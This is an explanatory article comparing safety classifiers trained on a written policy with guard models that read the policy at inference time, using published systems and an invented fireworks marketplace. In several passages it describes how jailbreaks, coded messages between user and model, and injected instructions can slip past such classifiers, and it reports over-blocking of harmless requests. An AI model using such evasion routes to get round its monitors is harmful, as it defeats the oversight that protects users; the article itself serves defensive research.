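# Safety classifiers: training the policy in or supplying it at inference time

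## Two places where a written policy can enter a safety classifier

A safety classifier is a model, separate from the language model that talks to the user, that judges whether a text breaks a policy. The policy is a set of written rules about what content is acceptable. Companies that run chatbots and similar products use safety classifiers to screen users' requests, the model's answers, or both. When a classifier flags a text, the surrounding system can refuse the request, cut the answer short, call in a human reviewer or pass the request to a different model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, from Claude developer Anthropic, describes the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 as smaller automated systems that detect protected biology tasks and harmful outputs. Anthropic passes flagged requests to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

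A developer can get a policy into a safety classifier in two ways. One is to turn the policy into examples and train the classifier on them, as Anthropic did for its Constitutional Classifiers. The other is to include the policy's text in the classifier's prompt on every call, which is how OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works.

### Where a classifier sits, and why developers add one

An input classifier checks the request before the model answers. The request can include more than the user's latest message. According to Anthropic's support pages for Fable 5, the checks also cover memory, files, web search results and content from connected services, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. An output classifier checks the answer and can catch harmful content that the model produced in response to an innocent-looking request.

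An input classifier can miss a disguised request, and an output classifier that sees only the answer can miss harmful content if the user and the model have agreed on a code that makes it look harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses both classifiers and trains the input classifier to block attempts to set up such codes. A later system from the same line of work, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), adds an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

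Developers already train their main models to refuse harmful requests, but jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards, can defeat that training. To measure how much a classifier adds, Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the prompts from a red-teaming programme (a paid, organised effort to break the safeguard). They counted an attack as successful if the answer held at least half the detail that a model without safety training would give. Attacks succeeded on about 16% of the prompts with the model without safety training, and on about 14% with the safety-trained model. An input classifier reduced the figure to 2%, and input and output classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%.

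The unprotected model's rate was low, probably because red teamers had reworded their questions so heavily that the answers no longer contained the harmful content. This left safety training little room to show an effect, so the drop from 14% to 0.5% is more informative.

There are also practical reasons to use a separate classifier. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues found that training a model on successful attacks did not generalise reliably, for example from ordinary text to computer code. A separate classifier also leaves the main model's training unchanged, and it can allow a developer to release a model it would otherwise hold back. Fable 5 derives from Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had declined to release to the general public because of its hacking ability. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Fable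 5 would have the same ability without safeguards.

### The formal distinction

Let x be the text under review and P the policy. A **fixed classifier** computes f(x). P is not an input because it was already used in training: people or language models used it to write or label examples, and training adjusted the classifier's weights, θ, until its outputs matched the labels. The weights therefore depend on the policy, which can be written as θ(P), and they don't change after training.

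OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that traditional classifiers have to infer the rules from what unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from safe ones, because the policy text plays no direct part in the judgment. If the examples do not cover a case, its score depends on how the learned pattern happens to apply, even if the written policy addresses that case explicitly.

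A **policy-in-prompt guard model** computes g(P, x). Developers train its weights to apply whatever policy the prompt contains. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) writes the model's output as P(y | r, x), where P now denotes probability, r is the set of rules that make up the policy, x is the dialogue and y is the verdict. Its training data includes about 40,000 different generated policies, which makes it hard for a model to do well by memorizing one of them. *SingGuard* (2026) treats the policy as a list of rules, {r₁, …, rₙ}, that can change at inference time, when the finished model is in use. Its guard model reasons through the list rule by rule.

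If we replace the policy P with a new policy P′ and keep the text x the same, g(P′, x) can differ from g(P, x) on the next call. However, f(x) stays the same until somebody trains new weights, θ(P′).

A classifier that uses a prompt does not necessarily belong to the second group. Sharma and colleagues wrap each text for their input classifier in fixed instructions that describe the task of spotting chemical-weapons content and coded messages. These instructions do not include the detailed lists of categories used to create the training data. Because the instructions are the same on every call, the classifier is still a function of x alone. A **prompted classifier**, which is a general-purpose language model that a developer instructs to classify without training it for the task, also has the form g(P, x). Researchers often use it as a baseline.

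### A marketplace policy and three listings

An invented example will serve for both designs. An online marketplace runs a language model that writes listings from sellers' notes, and a safety classifier screens each draft. The policy has two rules:

- **F1.** Sellers may offer consumer fireworks.
- **E1.** Sellers may not offer homemade explosives.

The first of three drafts offers twelve factory-sealed fountains with their original safety labels, which F1 allows. The second offers a powerful explosive charge from the seller's own workshop, which E1 bans. The third offers a build-your-own firework kit with cardboard tubes, a fuse and a booklet, but no powder. Neither rule settles this borderline case, because the kit is a consumer product related to fireworks, but a buyer who finishes it will have made an explosive at home.

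"Harmful" here always means harmful under a given policy. The policy that Sharma and colleagues wrote for their chemical-weapons classifier lists both the chemistry of fireworks and creating a bomb as harmless, because the classifier is meant to catch only chemical weapons. The workshop charge should pass that classifier but fail the marketplace's check.

For the firework kit, the two designs would work with the following inputs and outputs (the values are invented).

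| | Fixed classifier, f(x) | Policy-in-prompt guard model, g(P, x) |
|---|---|---|
| Receives | The kit listing | Rules F1 and E1, and the kit listing |
| Returns | A score of 0.58 | Violation: 1. Rule: E1. Rationale: the buyer would assemble an explosive device at home. |
| Result depends on | The labels of similar listings in the training data | The model's interpretation of the wording of E1 |

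The right-hand column follows the format in OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*. The policy goes in the system message, the part of a prompt that holds the operator's instructions, and the listing goes in the user message. The operator can ask for just a 0 or 1, a label with the rule number, or a label with a short rationale. The guide recommends a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and borderline examples.

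A verdict that comes with a rationale can still be wrong. A guard model could just as well return 0 and cite F1, since the marketplace has not decided how to treat kits. But the rationale shows the operator which rule needs clearer wording. For ambiguous cases like this one, OpenAI advises writing a route to manual review into the policy.

### Thresholds and error rates

To turn the fixed classifier's score of 0.58 into a decision, the operator has to choose a **threshold**, the score above which the classifier blocks a text. This choice affects the **false-positive rate**, which is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags, and the **attack success rate**, which is the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain harmful content.

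Suppose the marketplace tests its classifier on 1,000 harmless drafts and on 200 jailbreak attempts, in which sellers use disguised wording to get a listing for a homemade explosive. Suppose also that the language model complies every time, so only the classifier can block these listings. The counts below are invented.

| Threshold | Harmless drafts flagged (of 1,000) | False-positive rate | Attacks that get through (of 200) | Attack success rate | Firework kit (0.58) |
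|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.4% | 60 | 30% | Passes |
| 0.5 | 15 | 1.5% | 20 | 10% | Blocked |
| 0.3 | 70 | 7% | 6 | 3% | Blocked |

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless drafts. With 100,000 harmless drafts a day, even a false-positive rate of 1.5% would wrongly block 1,500 listings. In real use, the language model would refuse some attacks itself, so the attack success rate describes the whole system, while the false-positive rate in the table describes only the classifier.

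False positives can look absurd to users. When a writer at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", the system moved the question to a less capable model, though the same question later got a normal answer.

Bielik Guard, a family of safety classifiers for Polish, shows the same trade-off. Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, found that their first version was too sensitive to crime-related content and recalibrated the threshold. For the smaller model, the false-positive rate on real user prompts fell from 1.20% to 0.63%. On a separate set of 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, the share it caught fell from 70.2% to 55.7%. Wróbel and colleagues attribute the difference between the versions to the threshold alone. The threshold may not explain the entire difference, because the area under the ROC curve, which averages over all possible thresholds, also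 fell on the toxic prompts, from 0.974 to 0.959, and changing only the threshold would not have affected it.

Developers usually fix a tolerable false-positive rate, then maximize protection within it. Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits. One limit was a rise of at most 0.5 percentage points in false positives on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs.

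A guard model that returns only 0 or 1 gives the operator no score to set a threshold on. The operator has to make it stricter or more lenient by rewording the policy, unless the software also exposes the probability the model assigned to its answer.

### From fixed labels to policies in the prompt

The first tools developers could use for this purpose came from the moderation of online comments and posts, and their labels were fixed. Google's Perspective API scores a text for toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. OpenAI's moderation service had eleven categories in 2023, and Microsoft's Azure service had four, each with a severity grade. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) objected in *Llama Guard* that each tool enforced one policy and that customers could not adapt it to another. The tools also did not distinguish between a user asking for something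 harmful and a model supplying it.

Llama Guard, which Inan and colleagues built at Meta, falls between the two designs. They wrote a taxonomy of six categories of harm, in which explosives come under "Guns & Illegal Weapons", and had an in-house team label 13,997 prompts and responses by it. They used three quarters of this data to fine-tune Llama2-7b, a language model with seven billion parameters. A fixed classifier could be trained the same way, but Inan and colleagues also included the taxonomy in the prompt of every training example and varied it. In some examples they removed categories that the text did not violate. In others they removed every category that the text did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorise which number meant weapons.

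The right answer for the workshop charge from the marketplace is "unsafe" when the prompt includes the weapons category and "safe" when every category that covers the charge is removed, although the text is the same. A classifier of the form f(x) cannot give both answers. Llama Guard computes g(P, x) with weights that depend on one policy, P₀, the six-category taxonomy. An operator can replace the category list using the template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, which has a slot for the categories and separate versions for user input and model output.

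It is less clear how closely the model follows a replacement policy. Inan and colleagues tested it on 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every violating prompt scores above every harmless one.

| Classifier and policy | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard with its own taxonomy | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories | 0.847 |
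| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories and two to four examples of each | 0.872 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.856 |

Inan and colleagues regard this as evidence of adaptability, and Llama Guard did beat OpenAI's service on OpenAI's own data when the prompt included examples. Yet the new categories alone added only 0.010, and the model did nearly as well with the wrong policy in its prompt. The two policies overlap on hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, so the test can barely distinguish a model that applies the new rules from one that still applies the old ones. Hoover and colleagues judge that, outside areas related to toxicity, Llama Guard's ability to adapt to new taxonomies without examples remains limited.

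Later developers focused training on handling policies that change, as with DynaGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, both released in 2025. *LPG* (2026) gives the usual argument for this kind of model, which is that operators' rules are too varied to list in advance and change faster than anyone can retrain a classifier. Evaluation has changed too, and *AdaGuard* (2026) tests guard models on policies held back from training as well as on established safety benchmarks.

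Some classifiers still have fixed outputs. Bielik Guard uses an encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers and doesn't generate text. A final layer converts those numbers into five scores between 0 and 1, for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. The smaller version has 124 million parameters, compared with Llama Guard's seven billion. It learned its policy from 6,885 Polish texts rated by more than 1,500 volunteers, and the training target for each category was the share of raters who had chosen it. To get a score for firework kits, the marketplace would have to add an output and retrain the model.

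A comparison of the two designs has to cover accuracy, both under the policy a classifier was built for and under a policy that is new to it. It also has to cover robustness to attack, which for the marketplace means catching sellers who disguise what they are selling. Universal jailbreaks need separate treatment because each is a single prompting strategy that gets detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain, so discovering one can undo the whole safeguard. The comparison also has to include the computing and delay on each call, the labour of building the classifier, and the work of revising it, such as getting it to apply a new rule once the marketplace has decided about firework kits.

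## Turning a constitution into training data and a fixed classifier

A fixed classifier learns its policy from labelled examples, and few organisations have enough examples that match their own rules. In *Granite.Trust Policy Tools*, Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026) report that, while working on AI policies at IBM, they found few datasets on how a chatbot should handle questions about a company's competitors. One public safety dataset had fewer than ten examples on child safety. It is also often unclear what guidelines shaped the replies in public datasets.

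Sharma and colleagues instead had a language model write the training examples, known as synthetic data, from a constitution, which is a policy written as lists of harmful and harmless categories. They used this method for a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which red teamers attacked. They used an improved version for a later system that covered only chemical weapons. They left some details out of the publication to protect the system's security.

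To see the steps, suppose the marketplace wants a fixed classifier for rule E1, which bans homemade explosives.

### Writing the two lists

The harmful list defines what the classifier should flag, and the harmless list defines what it should allow. For chemical weapons, the harmful list covers acquiring, producing and delivering certain restricted chemicals, and getting around the controls on their sale. Anthropic's announcement of the work gives the example of allowing a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas.

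The harmless list for chemical weapons covers ordinary chemistry, such as household products and school experiments; wrongdoing that involves no chemical weapons, such as phishing; and everyday requests, such as a cooking lesson. Some of the everyday entries reuse phrases from the harmful list in innocent settings, such as scaling up agricultural production, purifying natural gas or developing a release system for a computer program. These entries make it harder for the classifier to classify correctly from suspicious words alone.

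For E1, the marketplace might write the following categories.

| List | Group | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Homemade explosives | A device the seller built; explosive powder the seller mixed |
| Harmless | Related goods | Factory-sealed fireworks; books on the history of mining |
| Harmless | Other banned goods | Counterfeit handbags; stolen phones |
| Harmless | Everyday goods | Phone chargers; bicycles |

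Baracaldo and colleagues arrived at a similar two-sided format for IBM's policy files. For each risk, one field lists what a reply cannot contain and another lists what it may contain. They wanted entries that lawyers could write and software could use. In their experience, discussions among the people responsible for a policy easily end in rules too abstract to act on, and free-form text leaves room for conflicting interpretations.

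### Generating examples and removing refusals

A safety-trained model would refuse to write many of the harmful examples, so Sharma and colleagues use a **helpful-only model**, which is trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. It writes queries that cover the categories, and then both harmful and harmless answers to each query.

For the category "a device the seller built", the model might write a seller's request for a listing for a workshop-made explosive charge. One answer would advertise the charge. Another might explain how to hand old explosives over to the authorities. The output classifier never sees the request, so it gets two texts on the same subject with opposite labels.

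Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses or goes off topic. If a refusal stays in the data labeled "harmful", the classifier learns to flag polite apologies. Sharma and colleagues therefore prompt another language model to filter out the refusals.

This filter can fail in other languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one such failure in building HaloGuard, an open-weights input classifier that the company Astroware trained by a method modelled on Anthropic's. During translation, one model refused in Swahili, and a filter that searched for English phrases let the refusal into the data as a harmless example. Astroware switched to a filter that measures how similar in meaning each text is to 16 standard refusals and discards any text that scores above 0.72. Refusals in various languages scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and genuine texts between 0.40 and 0.61.

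### Augmenting the examples

The next step is data augmentation, which means making altered copies of an example that keep its meaning and label. Sharma and colleagues translate and paraphrase the texts, vary the system prompt, rewrite texts in the style of known jailbreaks, and combine these changes. The request for the workshop-charge listing might become a message in Polish, a chatty paraphrase, or a story scene in which a character dictates the listing, all still labeled "harmful".

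The alterations can themselves mislead the classifier if only harmful texts have them. An early version of HaloGuard's training data included translations of harmful texts but not of harmless ones. The classifier learned to associate non-Latin scripts with harm and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence. The developers then translated harmless texts as well, and they now apply the same disguises, such as role-play or code formatting, to both kinds of text. For the marketplace, this would mean translating both the listing for factory-sealed fountains and the one for the workshop charge into Polish.

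Secret codes are a deliberate exception. The input classifier should block any attempt to set one up, whatever the message contains, even though this also blocks some harmless puzzles and language games.

### Adding ordinary texts

The generated data is full of weapons and near misses, but most real traffic involves neither. Sharma and colleagues add a fixed pool of harmless inputs and outputs so that the classifier also learns what ordinary requests look like. Outside contractors supplied this data, and none of it came from users' conversations. The marketplace could ask staff to write a few thousand notes and listings for items such as bicycles and lamps.

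HaloGuard's developers use separate data for two kinds of false positive. A boundary false positive is a harmless text close to a banned topic, such as a listing for legal fireworks. A baseline false positive is an everyday text that the classifier flags because of a superficial feature, such as an aggressive tone. Of their 1.26 million training and test records, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless texts close to a banned topic and 17% are everyday texts.

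HaloGuard's developers criticise earlier constitutional work for putting all harmless data into a single pool. This is only partly fair to Sharma and colleagues, whose constitution separates harmless chemistry from everyday requests and who also add the contractors' texts. But HaloGuard's developers are more systematic. They write a harmless counterpart for every harmful subcategory, and the build stops if one is missing.

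### Training the input classifier

Both classifiers start as language models, which Sharma and colleagues fine-tune on the labelled texts. They train the input classifier to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), the same task a language model learns in its original training. Fixed instructions surround the user's text and end with an unfinished sentence, which the model completes by classifying the dialogue as harmful or not harmful. The probability of the "harmful" ending can serve as the score. Fine-tuning on the marketplace's data would raise this probability for the workshop charge and lower it for the sealed fountains.

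The alternative is a **value head**, a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state into a single number. Sharma and colleagues tried both methods on the input and output classifiers. Next-token prediction did better on both, by a larger margin on the input classifier. They hypothesize that it uses more of what the model has already learned about language, that describing the task in the instructions helps, and that the new parameters in a value head may overfit the training data. They still chose the value head for the output classifier because it made streaming simpler to implement.

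### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

Chatbots usually show an answer as the model produces it. An output classifier that waited for the complete answer would make the user wait too, so Sharma and colleagues built one that scores the answer after every token. If a score exceeds the threshold, the system stops the answer there.

Let s₁, s₂, …, s_T be the scores after each of the T tokens in an answer. Each score is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates whether the *complete* answer will be harmful, based on the tokens so far. The training example has only one label for the whole text, y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Training minimises this loss:

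L = λ · L_NTP + [L_BCE(y, p₁) + L_BCE(y, p₂) + … + L_BCE(y, p_T)]

L_NTP is the usual next-token prediction loss, weighted by λ. Sharma and colleagues include it as regularisation, which discourages the model from fitting the training examples too narrowly. The rest is a sum of binary cross-entropies, one for each prefix (opening stretch) of the answer. L_BCE(y, p) equals −ln p for a harmful text and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one, so the loss is small when the prediction p is close to the label y and grows quickly when the classifier is confidently wrong.

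The prediction pₖ after k tokens can be either the direct score, sₖ, or the running maximum, max(s₁, …, sₖ), which is the highest score so far. The invented scores below show how the two differ on a harmless listing that begins "A powerful charge for phones".

| Text so far | Direct score | Running maximum |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A powerful | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A powerful charge | 0.60 | 0.60 |
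| A powerful charge for | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| A powerful charge for phones | 0.05 | 0.60 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the system would stop the listing at "charge", and the user wouldn't see the rest. The later scores of 0.15 and 0.05 are correct, but they come too late because the classifier can't undo a stop when the next words turn out to be harmless.

The direct score does not reflect this. It counts the mistake at "charge" once, and its cross-entropies for the five prefixes add up to 1.46. With the running maximum, the same mistake counts again at every later token, so the sum is 3.08. Training on the running maximum therefore penalizes brief spikes in harmless text more heavily, and Sharma and colleagues found that it improved performance.

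It also makes training less stable. Only the token with the highest score so far affects the running maximum, so the other tokens get no correction from it. Early in training, when the scores are still poor, the classifier would learn from a few arbitrary tokens. With the direct score, every token gets its own correction. Sharma and colleagues therefore blend the two:

pₖ = (1 − ω) · sₖ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₖ)

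The weight ω starts at 0, so training begins with the direct score alone. It rises linearly to 1 over the first three quarters of training, after which only the running maximum counts.

The classifier may still score a harmless opening too high when a harmful text could begin the same way. "A powerful charge" could also open a listing for the explosive from the seller's workshop, which is labeled 1. If the two continuations are equally common in the training data, the direct loss for the shared opening is lowest at a score of 0.5. That score is a sensible forecast of how the text will end, but nothing in the opening breaks the policy. The running maximum should help somewhat, because a high score at "charge" adds to the loss at every later token in the phone listing, while in the explosive listing later tokens soon score higher and replace it as the maximum.

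*Constitutional Classifiers++* addresses the problem by changing how it weights the loss for a probe, a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations. The loss at each token is weighted in proportion to exp(zₖ/τ), where zₖ is the raw score averaged over the last 16 tokens and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless get almost no weight, so scoring a shared opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss. Tokens in a harmless text that the probe confidently scores as harmful get a large weight. The probe let the fewest attacks through with both the averaging and the weighting, and the most with neither.

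Streaming also carries the opposite risk, because the user keeps whatever appeared before the block. Sharma and colleagues checked this on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, of which the later system blocked 96.7%. When the output classifier had blocked an answer, they cut it off at the token that triggered the block and had a language model judge what was left. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts, the visible part was already harmful. In the red-teaming programme for the prototype, a bug in the software around the classifier also let users receive up to 128 more tokens after an answer had been flagged.

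### Setting the thresholds

The last step is to choose the thresholds for the two classifiers. Besides the limit on flagging harmless multi-turn WildChat conversations, Sharma and colleagues let the system flag at most 5% of harmless single-turn WildChat queries and add at most 5 percentage points to the refusal rate on OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal. The marketplace would set its own limits on flagging genuine listings.

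Their prototype put robustness first and refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's constitution, the false-positive rate on this traffic was about 1.74%, and fewer of the recorded attacks succeeded. They had changed the harmless categories, the augmentation and the thresholds together, so the improvement cannot be credited to any one of them. The new system also had an advantage because the red teamers had aimed their attacks at the old one.

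### Which ingredients matter

Sharma and colleagues tested some of the ingredients by changing one at a time and retraining the classifiers. They measured robustness as the share of jailbreaks a classifier caught while its false positives stayed within a fixed limit.

Classifiers trained with synthetic data from the harmless constitution's categories were over 40% more robust than classifiers trained without it, even though both sets were also trained on the contractors' pool of ordinary texts. Harmless examples help to catch attacks because they allow a lower threshold. Suppose the marketplace's classifier was trained without examples of legal fireworks and gives the sealed fountains a score of 0.7. The marketplace has to set its threshold above 0.7 to let them through, which also lets through a disguised explosive with a score of 0.6. If training on legal fireworks lowers the fountains'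 score to 0.2, the marketplace can lower the threshold to 0.5 and catch the explosive.

Some of this effect may come from the amount of training data, which also matters. Removing only one of the three harmless groups also made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier. No single group mattered most for both classifiers. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues further reduced false positives by adding the topics a classifier wrongly refused to the harmless list and retraining.

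The starting model matters too. They compared three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, with the same data and training settings:

- the base model, which had only learned to predict text;
- a version with further training to be helpful, honest and harmless;
- a version with additional training to be only helpful.

The base model made the best input and output classifiers, although a different kind of model is best at writing the training examples. Sharma and colleagues think that safety training gives a model a concept of harm that interferes with learning the constitution's. For example, a safety-trained model may have learned to treat any discussion of explosives as harmful, while their constitution covers only chemical weapons. Such a model would be a poor starting point for the marketplace's classifier, because the marketplace allows fireworks under F1. They suspect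 that the helpful-only version has a similar bias.

Robustness also rose with scale in three experiments:

- **Model size.** Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from models of five sizes with the same amount of data. Larger ones were consistently more robust, and larger input classifiers lost less of their performance on unfamiliar kinds of attack.
- **Amount of data.** Classifiers trained on larger subsets of the data were substantially more robust.
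- **Number of augmentations.** More kinds of alteration generally helped, in tests that used a quarter of the usual training data.

The later system wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 26% of those in GPQA, whose graduate-level questions are much harder. At equal robustness, larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of these questions, which suggests that some false positives result from a classifier's limited ability to interpret the chemistry.

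More training data does not help every kind of classifier. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* stopped improving after about a quarter of the dataset.

### Where the policy can get lost

Leaving out a category is one way to lose part of the policy. The marketplace's lists have no entry for build-your-own firework kits, so the generator may never write about them. If it doesn't, a kit's score will depend on whether the kit looks more like the factory fireworks or the homemade devices in the data.

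HaloGuard's developers try to avoid such gaps by dividing their policy into 2,940 subcategories. They argue that a broad instruction produces a few typical examples over and over, so the data can only be as complete as the list of subcategories used to generate it. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) provides some experimental support for this. It presents a method from the company Plurai for training a small classifier on a single custom rule. The method breaks the subject of the rule into dimensions and lists possible values for each. As Mazza and Levi used more of these values to generate data, the examples covered more of the test cases and the classifier became more accurate, though the gains shrank.

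A more detailed list still depends on somebody thinking of each case. Gaps in the harmless list are easier to find than gaps in the harmful list, because users complain when the classifier wrongly blocks them, while a seller whose forbidden item gets through has no reason to complain.

The generator can also misinterpret a rule. It might take "homemade" in E1 to mean "not from a well-known brand" and write listings for a small licensed fireworks maker as examples of violations. Augmentation would then copy the mistake into other languages and styles, and reviewing the written policy would not reveal it.

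Mazza and Levi ran into this kind of error with a customer-service rule that requires the agent to give a set reply if a user repeats or rephrases the same message three times. The generator was supposed to write a dialogue in which the user did not do this. In the dialogue it wrote, the user asked whether adding bets to a combined wager raises the payout, whether adding bets lowers it, and whether removing bets lowers it. A second model flagged these as possibly three versions of one question, which would make the label wrong.

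To catch such errors, Mazza and Levi have one model argue for the intended label while two others act as judges. Unless both judges accept the label within two rounds, the system rewrites the example or eventually discards it. Classifiers trained on the checked data reached an accuracy of 0.85 on human-labelled examples. Accuracy was 0.58 without any check and 0.53 when a single model criticised and revised its own examples. Guessing would get about 0.5 on a balanced test.

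These figures probably overstate the problem for a pipeline like Anthropic's. Mazza and Levi asked specifically for borderline examples, which a generator is most likely to mislabel, and they trained on only 1,000 examples per rule. But the same model, GPT-5-mini, wrote and judged the examples, so if it consistently misapplies a rule, their check may miss the mistake.

Sharma and colleagues also had trouble with borderline examples. For the prototype, they generated extra training data by automated red teaming, in which a language model invents attacks. The model outlines a conversation and then fills in each stage, producing long, multi-turn attacks. At first they kept every attack that drew a harmful answer, but classifiers trained on these refused too many harmless requests. Many of the attacks had drifted from the original question and no longer got an answer to it. They then kept only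 attacks whose answers overlapped enough with a helpful-only model's answer to the original question.

To balance the attacks, Sharma and colleagues added a similar number of harmless questions about dangerous topics, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, the two sets usually made up less than 2% of the training data. Both improved the prototype, but the researchers left them out of the later system because, in preliminary experiments, the supposedly harmless examples were too close to the harmful categories and made the labels less reliable.

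HaloGuard's developers deliberately look for borderline examples. Their harmless counterparts keep the topic and vocabulary of a harmful request but change its purpose, for instance from setting a fire to investigating one. The developers acknowledge that a counterpart that drifts into usable instructions teaches the classifier that dangerous content is safe, while one that is too general doesn't show where the boundary lies. Another model therefore compares the examples with the constitution and rewrites those that have drifted. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's researchers still list synthetic data aimed at the intended boundary as a direction for future work.

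## How a guard model applies a policy from its prompt

The marketplace can send rule E1 with every draft to a guard model that another developer has already trained to apply written policies. The marketplace then doesn't need to turn the rule into thousands of labelled listings.

### One call to gpt-oss-safeguard

gpt-oss-safeguard comes in two sizes, with roughly 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI fine-tuned both from gpt-oss, its family of open-weight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Using the four-part layout from OpenAI's guide, the marketplace might write this policy:

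| Part | Text (invented) |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Judge the listing under this policy. Return 1, 0 or REVIEW, the rule number and a one-sentence rationale. |
| Definitions | Consumer firework: a factory-sealed product with its original safety label. Homemade explosive: an explosive that the seller mixed or assembled. |
| Criteria | 1: the listing offers a homemade explosive (E1). 0: the listing offers consumer fireworks (F1) or unrelated goods. If E1 and F1 both apply, E1 takes precedence. REVIEW: firework kits without powder. |
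| Examples | "Twelve sealed fountains, original labels": 0, F1. "Hand-packed charge from my workshop": 1, E1. |

The precedence line settles the case of a seller who bundles sealed fountains with a workshop charge. The REVIEW line covers kits, so the model doesn't have to guess about them. OpenAI advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", which can cause confusion and false positives. It also recommends including four to six examples close to the boundary, some on each side, and repeating the output format just before them.

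In OpenAI's early tests, policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best, although the model could still give reasonable answers with policies of about 10,000 tokens. An operator can put several policies in one prompt, but OpenAI found that each additional policy slightly reduces accuracy. A marketplace with rules for thirty kinds of product would therefore have to shorten them or split them across several calls.

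To check the firework kit, the marketplace's software sends the model this policy, the kit listing, and a line that sets the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. The model first writes in a reasoning channel, where it can compare the listing with the definitions and then with each criterion. It then writes its answer in a separate output channel, in the format the policy specifies. Here the answer should be REVIEW, and the software passes the listing to a member of staff.

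The default reasoning effort is medium. Higher effort lets the model work through more sections of the policy and how they interact. A listing for sealed fountains hardly needs this. OpenAI suggests shortening the reasoning by lowering the effort instead of capping the output length, because a cap could cut the model off before it reaches a label.

The seller's text sits in the same prompt as the policy, so a seller can also try to slip in instructions to the classifier.

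### Why a guard model needs its own training

Any capable language model can read the marketplace's policy, but the idea of harm it has learned can interfere with how it applies that policy. Sharma and colleagues suspected this problem in safety-trained starting models. An operator's policy may also ban things nobody would call dangerous. Hoover and colleagues cite Air Canada, which had to honour refunds its chatbot had offered by mistake. No standard list of harms includes offering a refund, but an airline may well want a classifier to catch it.

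A model that ignores the policy in its prompt can look accurate when the policy matches the usual view of harm, as it could in Llama Guard's test on OpenAI's categories. It fails when the policy conflicts with that view, which is when an operator most needs a custom policy.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test that suggests how much the extra training adds. The model received several policies at once, and a text counted as correct only if the model labeled it correctly under all of them. The original gpt-oss-120b got 32.5% of the texts right, and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b got 46.3%. Since gpt-oss-safeguard-120b derives from gpt-oss-120b, the extra training explains the gain. Some of the gain may reflect familiarity with how OpenAI's experts label content rather than a better ability to follow any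 policy.

### Opposite labels for the same text

The most direct way to make a model use the policy is to train it on the same text under two policies that give it different labels. For example, if a second marketplace bans all fireworks, the listing for sealed fountains appears twice in the training data, labeled 0 under the first marketplace's policy and 1 under the second's.

A model that ignored the policy would have to give both examples the same probability of a violation, q. Its cross-entropy loss on the pair would be

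−ln(1 − q) − ln q.

The loss is smallest at q = 0.5, where it equals 1.39, so the model can do no better than guess, even if it has learned that fireworks are dangerous. A model that uses the policy can output 0.05 in the first case and 0.95 in the second, which reduces the loss to 0.10.

Llama Guard's training included a limited form of this signal, because its developers removed violated categories and changed the label to "safe". Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) built CoPE's entire training set around it. CoPE is a nine-billion-parameter guard model, fine-tuned from Google's Gemma 2, that answers with a single token, 0 or 1. For each of seven subjects, including hate speech and drug sales, the developers wrote a moderately strict policy and four variants ranging from very permissive to very strict, then labelled the same texts under each policy.

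If policies differ only in strictness, a model could judge how severe a policy sounds and how bad a text looks, then compare the two without reading the policy's details. For some subjects, Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore also made three to five small edits to each policy, such as removing one group from those a hate-speech policy protects. The label for a text attacking that group then changes, although the policy sounds just as strict. With these edits, one starting policy yielded about 15 to 25 versions.

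The method works only if each policy gives a clear answer. If a policy bans "offensive content about protected groups", a model can fall back on its own sense of what is offensive and usually be right. To find such wording, Chakrabarti and colleagues had a language model rewrite each draft policy in different words with the same meaning. An automated labelling tool based on GPT-4 applied both versions to the same texts, and people reviewed only the texts on which the two disagreed. The developers revised the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 score above 0.9. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are true violations with the share of violations caught.)

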